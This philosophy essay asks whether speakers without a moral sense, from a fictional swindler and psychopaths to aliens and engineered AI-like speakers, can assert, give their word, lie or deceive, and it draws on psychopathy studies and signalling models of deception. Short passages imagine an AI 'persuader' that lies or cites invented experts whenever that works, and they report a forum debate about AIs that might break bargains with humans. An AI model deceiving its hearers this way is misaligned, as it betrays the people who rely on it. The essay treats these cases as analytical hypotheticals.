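The first premise rests on fairness. If two people are working together and only one takes the other into account, the one who doesn't is, in Almotahari's word, "mooching". He thinks conversation is somewhat like a contract. Suppose he asks a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help finding something. She says yes and begins to explain, and he replies that he was just curious and wishes her luck. He had no strong duty to help her before he asked, but now he has let her down.

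The third premise relies on a comparison between leaving a friend and leaving a chatbot. A man who walks away while a friend is in mid-sentence owes her an apology or an explanation, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the browser tab while it is answering. Some people feel that they should be polite to chatbots, but Almotahari compares them to gamers who dislike hurting animals in a video game. The gamers know that the animals aren't real, but the pretence still affects their feelings.

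Almotahari suggests that vulnerability would make a chatbot the kind of thing users could treat unfairly. People can feel small when someone disregards them in conversation, and if this is bad enough, it harms them. He thinks present-day models can't suffer that harm. But vulnerability is a doubtful test of whether a system respects its user. Imagine a system that couldn't be hurt but always worked out what its user wanted to know and shaped its answers accordingly. Its user could close the tab without wronging it because it couldn't be hurt, even though it took his goals into account.

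Almotahari would answer that respect which imposes no obligation in return isn't the kind that matters in conversation, and that an imitation of respect would have to do everything respect does, including placing obligations on the other party. He can use the word this way, but his definition of discursive respect covers only the weight a speaker gives to her partner's goal, not whether she can be harmed. The tab example shows that models lack discursive respect only if we add vulnerability to harm to the definition.

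#### Young children

Small children are vulnerable and talk all day, so Almotahari's treatment of them is a useful check on what his argument requires. He says that an adult talking with a very young child acts as something like a caretaker and does most of the work in the conversation. Dividing the work this way isn't unfair, so the child isn't mooching. Adults manage uncooperative children rather than blame them, and they don't expect a child's remarks to carry the usual implicatures. If a three-year-old says there is a café by the bridge, nobody should conclude that it's open.

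This is why Almotahari allows that young children assert only in the everyday sense of the word. But if he draws the line in the right place, children fall short mostly because of what they can't yet work out, and an amoral adult has no such difficulty. The swindler is very good at implicature. She tells a hesitating customer, "There were six seats left this morning", and lets him conclude that he should hurry.

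#### A boxer's respect

Does an amoral speaker lack discursive respect? Almotahari takes his general notion of respect from an early paper by Stephen Darwall, who defined it as a disposition to weigh some feature of a thing appropriately when deliberating and to act accordingly. Darwall's examples include the boxer who respects a left hook and an adventurer who respects the rapids of the Colorado. Each knows that he will suffer if he doesn't take the fist or the river into account, but neither thinks that morality limits what he may do to it.

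A clerk with no moral sense who sells tickets for a real ferry may be a better test than the swindler, who may be too dishonest. The clerk wants his passengers to come back, and he has learned that they do when he tells them what they need to know. A woman with a heavy suitcase asks when the next ferry leaves. He says ten o'clock, and adds that the lift is broken, so she should allow time for the stairs. He has weighed her goal in deciding what to say, and his answer is relevant, informative, true and clear. This isn't luck, because he would do the same for the next passenger. But he appears to respect her goal only in the sense that he takes it into account to get what he wants.

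Almotahari could object that the clerk doesn't give the woman's goal weight "appropriately", perhaps because he gives it weight only as a means to his own, while a respectful speaker gives it weight for her sake. The clerk would mislead her if he gained enough by it and could get away with it. But Almotahari says that a respectful speaker gets things right for her hearer unless there are overriding considerations, so everyone's disposition has exceptions. The clerk differs in which considerations he lets override his. And the fifth step requires only the *ability* to be a cooperative speaker, which the clerk exercises every working day.

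Darwall later adopted a stricter notion of respect. He rejected his earlier definition because it let a person respect someone without standing in any relation to them. He came to think that respecting someone means responding to their authority to make demands, as when someone says, "Hey you! Get off my foot!" A man who moves his foot only to avoid a punch hasn't respected the speaker in this sense. Almotahari invites readers who share Darwall's criticism to amend his own account. The amended account probably does exclude the clerk, who would help the woman with the suitcase without ever thinking that she had the authority to ask for an honest answer.

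But if respect means this, the first step loses much of its support. Under the Cooperative Principle, speakers should contribute what the conversation requires. The clerk does, and his passengers learn when the ferry leaves. Anyone who denies that he is cooperating would need to show that something goes wrong in the exchange itself. Almotahari might say that the woman would lose her reason to believe the clerk if she found out about his motives. She might well become more careful. Yet if she learned that he wanted her business and would lose it by giving false times, she would have a fairly good reason to go on believing him. Almotahari could reply that this reason is independent evidence of the clerk's reliability, so she would be treating him as a clock. If so, many ordinary exchanges between customers and shop assistants would fall short of the paradigm too.

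The strict reading also has an implausible consequence. Almotahari goes on to argue that a speaker incapable of discursive respect doesn't understand what it is for an English sentence to be true. He takes from Michael Dummett the idea that truth plays a part in conversation like the part winning plays in chess. A person who could sort final positions into wins and losses but didn't know that players try to win wouldn't understand what winning is. Likewise, a person understands truth only if she knows how to use it to regulate what she says to others.

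People can know how to do something they are currently unable to do, as a violinist with an injured hand still knows how to play her sonata. Almotahari answers that the violinist would recover the ability if the injury were removed, whereas a language model would need something added. But a person without a moral sense would also need something added before she could have respect in the strict sense. Almotahari's answer would therefore imply that the swindler doesn't understand what it is for "The ferry leaves at nine" to be true, yet her business depends on knowing that it isn't true and keeping her customers from finding out. Almotahari himself says that the typical bullshitter understands how truth ought to regulate what people say and is indifferent to it, so the swindler can also understand this without caring.

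### The liar

The swindler gives the pensioner her word without any good will towards him. One explanation is that giving one's word requires only appearing trustworthy. Hinchman's full definition of telling suggests this, since it covers insincere speakers by requiring only that a speaker intend to *represent* herself as making an entitlement available. Almotahari similarly says that to assert is to do one's part in a joint effort to share knowledge, or to make it seem that one is.

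Looking trustworthy is not enough on its own to give someone your word. Suppose a misprint in a phrasebook leads a tourist to greet a stranger with "The bridge is closed", believing that it means "Good morning". The stranger turns back because the tourist looks honest, but the tourist never gave his word about the bridge. Hume made the same point about promises in a passage that Reid quotes, where he says that someone who utters the words without knowing what they mean hasn't bound himself.

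Unlike the tourist, the swindler knows what she is offering. She expects the pensioner to treat her as answerable for the timetable and therefore to stop checking it. So a liar does have to understand the trust she abuses. Hinchman mentions David Simpson's view that a liar intends to exploit a relation of trust, and so commits a kind of betrayal. An opponent might argue that if nobody can exploit trust without understanding it, and only people with a moral sense understand it, then every liar has a moral sense, and the swindler isn't amoral after all.

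This argument conflates two parts of a moral sense, understanding what trust means to the person who gives it and being moved by that. The swindler knows that her victims feel betrayed when they find out, and she can explain why. She needs this knowledge to choose the right victims, but her work doesn't require her to care how they feel. So the argument excludes, at most, a speaker who has no moral concepts at all.

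Even a speaker with no moral sense might be able to give its word. A visitor who had never heard of wrongdoing could be puzzled at first that people stop checking a timetable once somebody has vouched for it. But it could learn that a person who vouches for something has to answer questions about it, and that people who can't answer usually decline to vouch. It would then understand why others rely on a person's word, and know how to give its own word falsely.

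## Psychopaths, children, aliens and engineered speakers

The ferry swindler is fictional, and a writer can easily give a fictional person exactly the abilities an argument needs. Psychopaths are the real people most like her. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) describes psychopathy as a set of traits that includes superficial charm, guiltlessness, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy. Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of the condition, thought that a lack of moral sense was one of its hallmarks. If he was right and psychopaths can make assertions, the argument against amoral assertion is unsound, whatever condition C is.

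Psychopaths can almost certainly assert things. Clinicians count dishonesty among the signs of psychopathy, and people are dishonest largely by asserting things they don't believe. But researchers dispute whether psychopaths lack a moral sense.

### Moral and conventional rules

Much of the dispute concerns a task psychologists first used to test children. A researcher describes something a pupil might do, such as talking in class or pulling another child's hair, and asks whether it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Someone who thinks the teacher's permission would make talking acceptable, but not hair-pulling, treats the rule against talking as conventional and the rule against hair-pulling as moral.

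James Blair gave psychopaths this task in 1995. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, his participants were patients in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. They had trouble telling the two kinds of rule apart. Levy (2013) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that this small group tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, whoever allowed it. This is the opposite of the mistake one might expect from people without a moral sense, which is to think that a teacher can permit hair-pulling. Blair thought the patients were trying to look reformed because they wanted to be released. Other philosophers have suggested that psychopaths may regard all rules as moral, which would make them a strange example of amoral people.

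Blair's explanation assumes that his patients could assert things. On his account, they told a researcher things they didn't believe so that he would think well of them. If so, they must have intended him to believe them and cared about how they appeared to him.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, as well as healthy people outside prison. To keep prisoners from trying to look reformed by condemning everything, they told participants that half of the listed acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well people did, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

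Levy thinks the new instructions changed what the task measures. Blair asked people what they themselves thought, whereas the prisoners in the later study could succeed by predicting what most people think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community calls wrong without sharing its views. The prisoners also knew how many acts belonged in each category, which made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in scores, as Levy would expect if participants were working out a pattern in how other people use moral words. Prisoners with the emotional deficits of psychopathy did worse, though total psychopathy scores made no difference.

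If Levy is right, the study doesn't show whether psychopaths have moral knowledge, because people could pass its test with or without moral views of their own. An online study in the United States tried to separate these possibilities by asking some people whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, the results suggest that psychopathy affects both personal standards and the understanding of what society condemns.

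The task may also be a poor test of morality. Levy points out that pinching someone causes pain but is less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. Some moral rules also depend on permission, as when boxers agree to be punched.

### Knowing and caring

Marshall and colleagues combined studies that used two other kinds of test. In sacrificial dilemmas, people decide whether to harm one person to save several, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train. In tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, people are scored on their reasons. For instance, they say whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and why. Those who appeal to general principles such as human rights score higher than those who appeal to self-interest.

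The analysis covered 23 studies and 4,376 participants. The average correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the tests of reasoning, so psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation on the dilemmas and about 1% on the tests. Results varied between studies. In one, psychopaths gave more weight to self-interest than other people did, but in another, from 1977, they reasoned at a higher level. Marshall and colleagues conclude that there is "at best modest support" for the common view that psychopaths fail to understand moral principles.

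Even the small correlation for the dilemmas may not reflect a failure of understanding. The atypical answer is to sacrifice one person to save several, and a convinced utilitarian would agree. Many of the participants were students or members of the public with somewhat raised scores, so we may learn little from them about the most severe cases.

Other studies suggest that psychopathic traits affect what people would do or feel more than what they judge to be right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The Brains Blog reports priming experiments that measured prisoners' reactions, which take less than a second and are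 hard to fake. Moral wrongs automatically triggered a negative response in prisoners low in psychopathy. This response was weak or absent in those high in psychopathy, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality.

The priming result is good evidence that psychopaths lack a feeling that other people have. Whether they therefore lack moral judgment depends on whether the feeling is part of the judgment. A magistrate who has sentenced burglars for thirty years may no longer feel anything about burglary but still judge it wrong.

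*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy was more closely related to people's views about making statements that frighten others than to their views about physical harm. The connection seemed to depend partly on how people thought they would feel if they heard such statements themselves. A man who says "I know where your children go to school" may see less wrong in frightening a neighbour because the remark wouldn't frighten him. He has still told his neighbour that he knows where the children go to school, even though his view of when it is acceptable to say this is unusual.

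Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, argues that researchers wrongly assumed that psychopaths have no emotions at all, and so expected to find people who couldn't make moral judgments. They didn't find them. Larsen suggests that psychopaths have weaker emotions to varying degrees, and that their moral judgments differ accordingly. This view fits the small average effects better than Cleckley's does.

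The evidence that psychopaths are less moved by right and wrong is fairly good, but the evidence that they don't understand the difference is weak. They are therefore good examples of people who make assertions with little moral motivation, but they don't show that someone with no moral concepts could make assertions.

Levy also argues that psychopaths have trouble imagining themselves in the past and future, and therefore don't fully understand what a person is or why persons are valuable. He uses this to excuse them from much of the blame for harming people. Someone who denies that amoral agents can make assertions could add that nobody can give her word to a person without knowing what a person is. But to give someone her word, a speaker only has to understand that he has beliefs and may rely on what she says. She can understand this without seeing why his life matters. If Levy is right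 that psychopaths have trouble imagining their future, though, the threat of losing credibility will affect them less, because they will care less whether people believe them next year.

### Young children

Most children start stating simple facts, such as "Daddy gone", in their second year. By about three, many also say things they know to be false, for example by denying that they took a biscuit. Levy reports that children as young as three can reliably tell moral rules from conventional ones.

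Children seem to state facts a year or more before anyone can show that they grasp moral rules. But the tests of moral understanding may be too difficult for younger children. A two-year-old could hardly follow a question about what would be acceptable if a teacher changed the rules, yet she may be distressed when another child cries, which could be the beginning of a moral sense. Philosophers also disagree about whether a toddler's remarks are full assertions, so toddlers are weak evidence for either side.

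A three-year-old's denials are also hard to interpret. When a boy with crumbs on his chin says "I didn't eat it", he may want his mother to believe him, or he may only have learned that saying this sometimes puts off a scolding. He meets Grice's conditions only if he wants her to believe him. Many children his age also fail false-belief tests, so they may understand that hitting is wrong before they understand what a belief is.

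Older children with callous-unemotional traits, who show little guilt or empathy, are a better test because they can speak fluently. According to *Callous-Unemotional Traits Moderate Anticipated Guilt and Wrongness Judgments to Everyday Moral Transgressions*, they have difficulty telling moral rules from conventional ones. They say that if an adult gives permission, hitting someone is as acceptable as leaving the classroom. One might have expected Blair's patients to make this mistake. Yet if a boy who thinks this way tells his teacher that another pupil has left the classroom, he seems to assert it just as any other child would. He can be wrong, the teacher can ask him how he knows, and she may stop believing him if he keeps making things up.

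### Five imagined speakers

Real people who lack a moral sense usually lack other things too, so it helps to imagine speakers who lack only that. Suppose a society of aliens shares information because all its members benefit. If one of them says that a canyon is safe to cross, others may ask how it knows, and it has to answer or withdraw the claim. They stop dealing with anyone who is often wrong. They have no words for right and wrong, and they feel no guilt or indignation. This example is invented, but it loosely resembles C. A. J. Coady's example of Martians whose reports are always false.

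These aliens meet the conditions of intention, commitment and sanction. They avoid bad sources of information, as people avoid a broken clock, but they also distinguish an alien that withdraws a mistaken claim from one that keeps repeating it, even when the mistake was harmless. They think a speaker has to answer for a claim even when the listener is too weak to punish anyone. Like the amoral chess player, they understand that a standard applies to what they do.

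These aliens can also vouch for what they say, but this may not count as giving their word. If giving one's word requires recognising a moral duty to be honest with others, they can't do it. Even then, their society has everything else that makes people's reports useful, and it's hard to see why we should say that nobody there has ever told anyone anything.

Now suppose one of them comes to live among humans. It is like the intelligent aliens outside morality that Practical Ethics imagined. It still wants to share information, but it has to learn what humans expect of a speaker. At first it might not realise that "I'll see you at six" is more than a forecast, or that misleading people hurts them as well as inconveniencing them. Once it can predict how people will take its words and knows what they may ask of it, it can assert things to them. But it may not be open to sanction. At home, it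 lost something when the others stopped listening. If it needs nothing from humans, their distrust may not be bad for it, and it is in the same position as the hermit. Butlin and Viebahn's theory could then imply that it stopped making assertions when it moved, although it speaks just as it did before.

Bernard Williams described something close to the third speaker, an engineered reporter built to state only what it takes to be true. It has no other aim, so it isn't trying to inform anyone and would keep stating facts in an empty room. It therefore fails Grice's conditions, though it may meet Williams's later definition if it has beliefs to express.

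The fourth speaker, an engineered persuader, is built to make its listeners believe certain things and says whatever will achieve this. It is also hypothetical, though it resembles the bullshitter whom Almotahari discusses. If the persuader wants a man to believe that a bridge is closed, it may tell him so, show him a photograph or cite an engineer who doesn't exist. It plainly meets Grice's conditions. If it understands challenges as well as the swindler does, it can also commit itself and give its word. Its listeners can frustrate its aim by no longer believing it. Whether this is bad for the persuader depends on whether having an aim is enough for having interests.

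The last speaker is an imitator, which reproduces human talk without keeping track of what is true. It resembles Butlin and Viebahn's example of a model trained only to predict the next word. If someone asks "Is the bridge closed?", the imitator may answer "Yes, I saw the barrier", because people often say such things. Asked to defend this, it produces what people usually say when they defend themselves. It may say "I take it back", but it could just as easily repeat the claim a moment later if that sounded natural.

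| Speaker | Intention and belief | Commitment | Sanction | Giving one's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien at home | Yes. It wants the others to believe what it believes. | Yes. It answers challenges or withdraws its claims. | Yes. The others shun it, and it needs their help. | Yes, unless a pledge has to be moral. |
| Alien among humans | Yes, once it can predict how people will take its words. | Yes, once it learns what people may ask of it. | Only if it needs something from people. | Yes, once it knows what people rely on, unless a pledge has to be moral. |
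| Engineered reporter | No for Grice, because it has no aims for its hearers. Perhaps for Williams, if it has beliefs. | Doubtful. It corrects its errors but may not see that anyone is entitled to an answer. | No. It can state facts whether or not anyone believes them. | No. It doesn't invite anyone to trust it. |
| Engineered persuader | Yes. It wants its hearers to believe what it says. | Yes, if it understands that a challenge calls for an answer. | Yes, if frustrating its aim is bad for it. | Yes, if it knows what its hearers rely on, unless a pledge has to be moral. |
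| Imitator | No. It has no view about the bridge and no aims for its hearers. | No. Its defences and retractions are imitations too. | No. It has nothing to lose. | No. It offers nothing for hearers to rely on. |

The reporter has a weaker claim to make assertions than the persuader, even though the reporter never says what it disbelieves and the persuader lies whenever lying works. Neither has a moral sense, so the difference must lie elsewhere. The persuader has aims that depend on its hearers. If engineers also gave the reporter the aim of making sure people know the facts, it would intend its hearers to believe it, and it would fail in that aim when they didn't. It would also have a reason to answer their questions. This change would strengthen its claim under every condition without giving it any idea of right and wrong. By contrast, giving the aliens at home a moral sense would only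 remove the doubt about whether their pledges are real.

A speaker might also have aims foreign to ours and still never lie. In an online forum discussion of how people might find such an AI, one participant imagines people running simulated societies of AIs that know nothing of our world and reading what the AIs say to each other. These AIs need to be honest about their own policies, because otherwise they couldn't think and plan together. Some of them might therefore sincerely adopt a policy of keeping their agreements with anyone who makes them a fair offer. Suppose people ask one of these AIs to protect humanity in return for half the universe. It never lies, so its yes or no must be truthful. If it prefers the deal to no deal and can bind its future self, it will make itself into an agent that keeps the bargain, and then say yes.

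A critic in the same discussion replies that agents can most easily be honourable when they are very similar to each other. Even if they talked sincerely among themselves about honour in general, this would tell us little about how they would treat outsiders. They might also decide, on reflection, that nobody reasonable would blame them for breaking an agreement with a creature whose aims they found worthless. The proposer claims only that at least one evolved mind in ten billion would be honourable in this way, but both agree that an evolved mind is much more likely to be honourable in this way than to happen to share human values.

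They disagree about whether the AI would keep its word, which is a different question from whether it could give its word. The AI's honesty also needn't come from a moral sense, since it began as a requirement of planning with others. Refusing to lie even when lying would benefit it doesn't show that an agent has even a narrow moral sense. A chess player may refuse to make illegal moves she could get away with simply because she wants to play chess.

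### "Stealing is wrong"

Statements about right and wrong are a harder case than statements about bridges. Suppose the swindler meets a pensioner whose wallet has just been stolen. To win his trust, she says, "Stealing is wrong." She might be asserting that stealing is wrong, only reporting that people think so, or doing neither.

Internalism about moral motivation gives a reason to doubt that the swindler believes stealing is wrong, but not that she asserts it. Internalists hold that anyone who judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it, while externalists hold that a person can make the judgment without being motivated at all. The swindler has no motivation not to steal, so an internalist will say that she doesn't judge stealing to be wrong. She could still assert that it is, since liars also assert things they don't believe.

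An internalist could reply that she doesn't understand the word. Larsen describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who thinks that moral beliefs consist of dispositions to feel. In it, Mary grows up alone without moral feelings and then learns moral theory from the classic books. She can say which acts violate which principles, but Prinz thinks that she has no genuine moral view until these acts disturb her. Cleckley similarly compared the psychopath to a colour-blind man who can repeat colour words but can't realise that he doesn't understand them.

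The comparison with colour-blindness supports the opposite conclusion about assertion. A colour-blind man who says that the tomatoes in the bowl are red has made a claim about the tomatoes, even if he is relying on his wife or on the label. If his wife tells him that she bought green ones, he will take it back. He doesn't know what red looks like, but he can be right or wrong about which things are red, and he can answer for what he says. Mary can make claims about wrongness in the same way, by relying on her books.

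Levy's case against psychopaths' moral knowledge doesn't depend on internalism. He thinks they don't believe the moral judgments they voice, and would say so if someone asked in the right way and they had no reason to make a good impression. When they call something wrong, they may mean only that people call it wrong. One test is to ask the swindler what she would say if everyone came to approve of stealing. If she would say stealing had stopped being wrong, she is talking about people's opinions. If she would say everyone was mistaken, she is making the same claim other people make when they call stealing wrong.

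However, her private meaning may not settle what she has asserted. The pensioner thinks she is condemning theft, and she knows this but doesn't correct him. If he asks why stealing is wrong, she can't answer by saying that most people think it is, because she has made herself answerable for the moral claim. If she had said "People here think stealing is wrong", she would only have to answer for a claim about local opinion. A newly arrived alien with no moral concepts would do better to use that sentence, since it is the only one of the two the alien understands. When the imitator says "Stealing is wrong", it neither condemns theft nor reports what people think.

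Even so, moral claims sound odd from a speaker who has only picked them up from others. Kelp (2020), in *Moral Assertion*, shows that this oddity also arises with people who aren't amoral. If a reliable friend tells you that tonight's match will be on at the local pub, you can pass this on, but if she tells you that it's immoral to drink there, passing that on without knowing why seems improper. Yet you may have learned a moral truth from her. Kelp points out that if someone tells you on the phone that an acquaintance did something immoral and the line then goes dead, you know that he did, though not what made it immoral.

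Kelp's explanation is that moral assertions have the function of giving hearers understanding. People seldom accept a moral claim without reasons, so speakers who never gave reasons would stop making moral claims. Hearers are more likely to accept the claim if the speaker adds that the pub makes small children wash the dishes. *The Explanation Proffering Norm of Moral Assertion* (Simion 2018) defends a similar view, on which a speaker should make a moral assertion only if she knows that it is true and gives an explanation suited to the context.

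The swindler could meet this standard if she has moral knowledge. She can explain why robbing a pensioner is worse than robbing a bank and apply the explanation to new cases, which is close to what the philosopher Alison Hills means by moral understanding. Sarah McGrath also requires people to grasp for themselves how an act's features make it wrong, and the swindler may be unable to do this. But the swindler's explanation could still help the pensioner's grandson grasp it, just as Stella can teach her pupils about evolution without believing in it. If the swindler falls short of Simion's standard, she has still made an assertion, though an improper one, like someone who states a fact she doesn't know.

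Some philosophers deny that anyone asserts anything by calling an act right or wrong. Weatherson constructs an argument for this view in *Norms of Assertion and Expressivism*, although he says he doesn't accept its conclusion. A prime minister rightly goes to war to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, but if her evidence had been slightly weaker, going to war would have been wrong. Her belief that war is right could therefore easily have been false, so she doesn't know that it is right. It still seems proper for her to tell parliament, "So, the right thing to do in the circumstances is to go to war." If people must assert only what they know, and she has done nothing improper, then she hasn't made an assertion. Perhaps she has expressed approval of the war instead.

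Anyone who rejects the knowledge rule can reject this argument too. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't apply only to amoral speakers, because a saint who called a war right wouldn't be making an assertion either. The saint would be expressing approval, which the swindler would only be pretending to have. The argument concerns only claims about what is right, so it gives no reason to doubt that the swindler makes an assertion when she says her ferry leaves at nine.

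## Lying, deception and truthfulness without a moral sense

People praise speakers as accurate, truthful or honest, and criticise them as misleading, deceitful or dishonest. An amoral speaker can be accurate, since even a thermometer can. Some of the other words describe only an effect on hearers, while others apply only if the speaker has made an assertion or has a certain kind of will.

### Definitions of lying

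*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a person lies if she makes a statement to someone, believes it to be false, and intends him to believe it is true. The ferry swindler does all this when she tells a pensioner that her ferry leaves at nine. She would be lying even if he didn't believe her.

Some philosophers deny that a liar has to intend to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who tells a college dean that he didn't cheat in an exam. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, but also that the dean punishes only students who confess. He isn't trying to deceive anyone, yet he seems to be lying. Carson's definition of lying therefore requires the speaker to guarantee the truth of what she says, but not to intend to deceive. Marsili (2017), in *You don't say!*, also leaves out the intention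 to deceive and defines lying as insincere assertion.

The traditional definition of lying requires only a statement, while most rival definitions require an assertion or something close to it, such as a guarantee. Suppose Bolin suspects that his friend Yin is secretly seeing someone. Yin has no girlfriend but wants Bolin to think he does. When Bolin asks, Yin answers in an ironic tone, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend." Yin hasn't asserted that he has a girlfriend, but he has made a statement that he believes is false and wants Bolin to believe, so he has lied under the traditional definition.

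The difference matters if, as Almotahari's argument might imply, the swindler can't make assertions because she lacks respect for her hearers. On a definition of lying that requires assertion, she couldn't lie either. This is hard to accept, because she is a clear example of a liar. Someone who denies that agents without a moral sense can make assertions can avoid the problem by adopting the traditional definition, on which the swindler lies by making a statement. But they then have to agree that Yin lied too, whereas many philosophers think he only misled his friend. Anyone who agrees with those philosophers about Yin, and also thinks the swindler lies, has to conclude that she makes assertions.

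A thermometer can't lie on either kind of definition. According to Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, a speaker makes a statement only if she believes her words have a standard use and intends her hearer to think she is using them that way. Thermometers have no such beliefs or intentions.

Chisholm and Feehan also think that every lie is a breach of faith. On their definition, a liar must believe that her hearer is justified in taking her to be sincere. Carson objects that a notoriously dishonest person then couldn't lie to people she knows distrust her. If the swindler knew that everyone in town had heard about her, for example, nothing she told them about ferries would be a lie by their definition.

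A few definitions mention morality. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, held that a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely. The swindler violates the pensioner's right even if the swindler doesn't recognise it, so she can lie in this sense. Alan Donagan says that a liar freely makes her statement to "another fully responsible and rational person", and "another" implies that the liar is one too. If the swindler's lack of moral feeling meant that she wasn't fully responsible, she couldn't lie to anyone, and nobody could lie to her. But Donagan's definition is too narrow. It implies that a father isn't lying when he tells his four-year-old that their dead dog has gone to live on a farm, because the child isn't fully responsible.

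### Deceiving without asserting

Reid thought that animals couldn't lie. In the modernised edition of his essay, he says that people speak of a fox as using tricks, but that it can't lie because it can't give testimony. He didn't think the obstacle was a lack of speech, since a man who can't speak can testify by signs and knows what a lie is as early as anyone else. Reid doesn't say whether the fox's tricks amount to deception.

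Deception doesn't require testimony. According to the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause him to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Immanuel Kant gives the example of a man who packs a bag as though he were going on holiday, to catch a thief. The swindler wears a captain's hat, so she may have deceived the pensioner before she speaks.

People can also deceive with true statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived John without lying.

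A fox may be unable to form the intention that the traditional definition requires. Many philosophers keep the word "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for the rest. But biologists want to distinguish animals that trick others from animals that merely cause mistakes, and they can't do this by asking what the animals intended.

### The firefly's flash

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* find mates by looking for the flashes of *Photinus* females. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate these flashes and eat the males they attract. Scientists call such cases functional deception, meaning that one organism misleads another to its own benefit, whether or not it intends anything.

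Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals evolve, gave an influential definition. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, discuss a version on which the use of a signal is deceptive if

1. the signal carries misinformation, which means that it makes a false possibility more probable or a true one less probable;
2. the sender systematically does better than she would if the receiver responded in the way that was best for him;
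3. the receiver systematically does worse than he would if he responded in that way.

The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* explains that a definition like this replaces the false belief in the traditional definition with a less accurate set of probabilities, and the intention with a benefit to the sender.

Suppose a male firefly is equally likely to meet a *Photinus* female (state A) or a *Photuris* female (state B). *Photinus* females always give the mating flash, and *Photuris* females give it a quarter of the time. In 1,000 meetings, he meets 500 females of each kind. All 500 *Photinus* females flash, and so do 125 of the others. Of the 625 flashes he sees, 500 come from a possible mate, so a flash raises the probability of state A from 0.5 to 500/625, or 0.8, and lowers the probability of state B to 0.2.

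Skyrms measures the information that a signal carries about a state as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the state's probability after the signal to its probability before. The flash carries log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits about state A and log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ −1.32 bits about state B. These changes in probability bring the male closer to the truth when the female is a *Photinus*, but take him further from it when she is a *Photuris*, in which case the flash carries misinformation.

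To see whether the other two conditions hold, suppose mating is worth 1 to the male and being eaten is worth −3. Before he sees a flash, approaching a female is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so he should stay away. After a flash, it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so he should approach. If the female is a *Photuris*, he does worse by approaching than by staying away, and she gets a meal because he approached. The flash therefore meets all three conditions.

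The trick works only while *Photuris* females don't use it too often. If they flash a proportion *r* of the time, a male gains (1 − 3*r*)/(1 + *r*) on average by approaching a flash. This is positive only if *r* is less than a third. Above that, males would do better to ignore flashes. Reid makes a similar point about people when he says that if nobody believed testimony, it would be useless even for deceiving.

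### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte think Skyrms's definition leaves out some cases of deception. People tell white lies that benefit the hearer, and in a study by Erat and Gneezy some participants were willing to tell a lie that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. Deception may not involve a signal, either. After a chimpanzee called Yeroen hurt his hand in a fight with a male called Nikkie, he limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp stopped Nikkie from attacking, Yeroen deceived him, but Nikkie may have lost nothing by leaving Yeroen alone.

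If harms and benefits aren't part of the definition, it needs another way to distinguish deception from error. Like Graham in his account of assertion, Artiga and Paternotte appeal to function, the effect that explains why something exists. In their view, something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming and succeeds in doing so. The firefly's false flash meets this definition because it exists to misinform. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call also misinforms the other monkeys, but its call is an error rather than deception because alarm calls don't exist to misinform.

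A function can come from natural selection or from somebody's intention. The swindler's printed timetable has the function of misinforming because she made it to misinform. Artiga and Paternotte's definition therefore covers both the swindler and the firefly, and it requires neither to have a moral sense. According to the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), its author had meant to defend the view that deception is a kind of manipulation, but gave it up partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's arguments.

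### Half-truths and mimics

One objection to functional definitions is that they count too much as deception. Imagine a flock in which every bird gives the same call for hawks and for snakes. When there is a snake, the call makes a hawk seem more likely too, so by Skyrms's measure it carries misinformation. But nobody is deceiving anyone, because all the birds have learned that the call means "hawk or snake". Skyrms can exclude this case unless the call benefits the callers and harms the listeners.

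McWhirter raised this problem in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*. He proposes that a signal is deceptive only if the sender uses it differently from how the rest of its population typically does. Artiga and Paternotte reply that a sudden mutation could make part of a population misuse a call. They would describe this as a collective error unless the misuse had spread because of its effect on listeners.

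Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that Skyrms's definition counts even some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. He treats a sender and a receiver whose interests only partly coincide as jointly managing a communication channel. They can make the best shared use of it, with neither exploiting the other, and still meet the definition.

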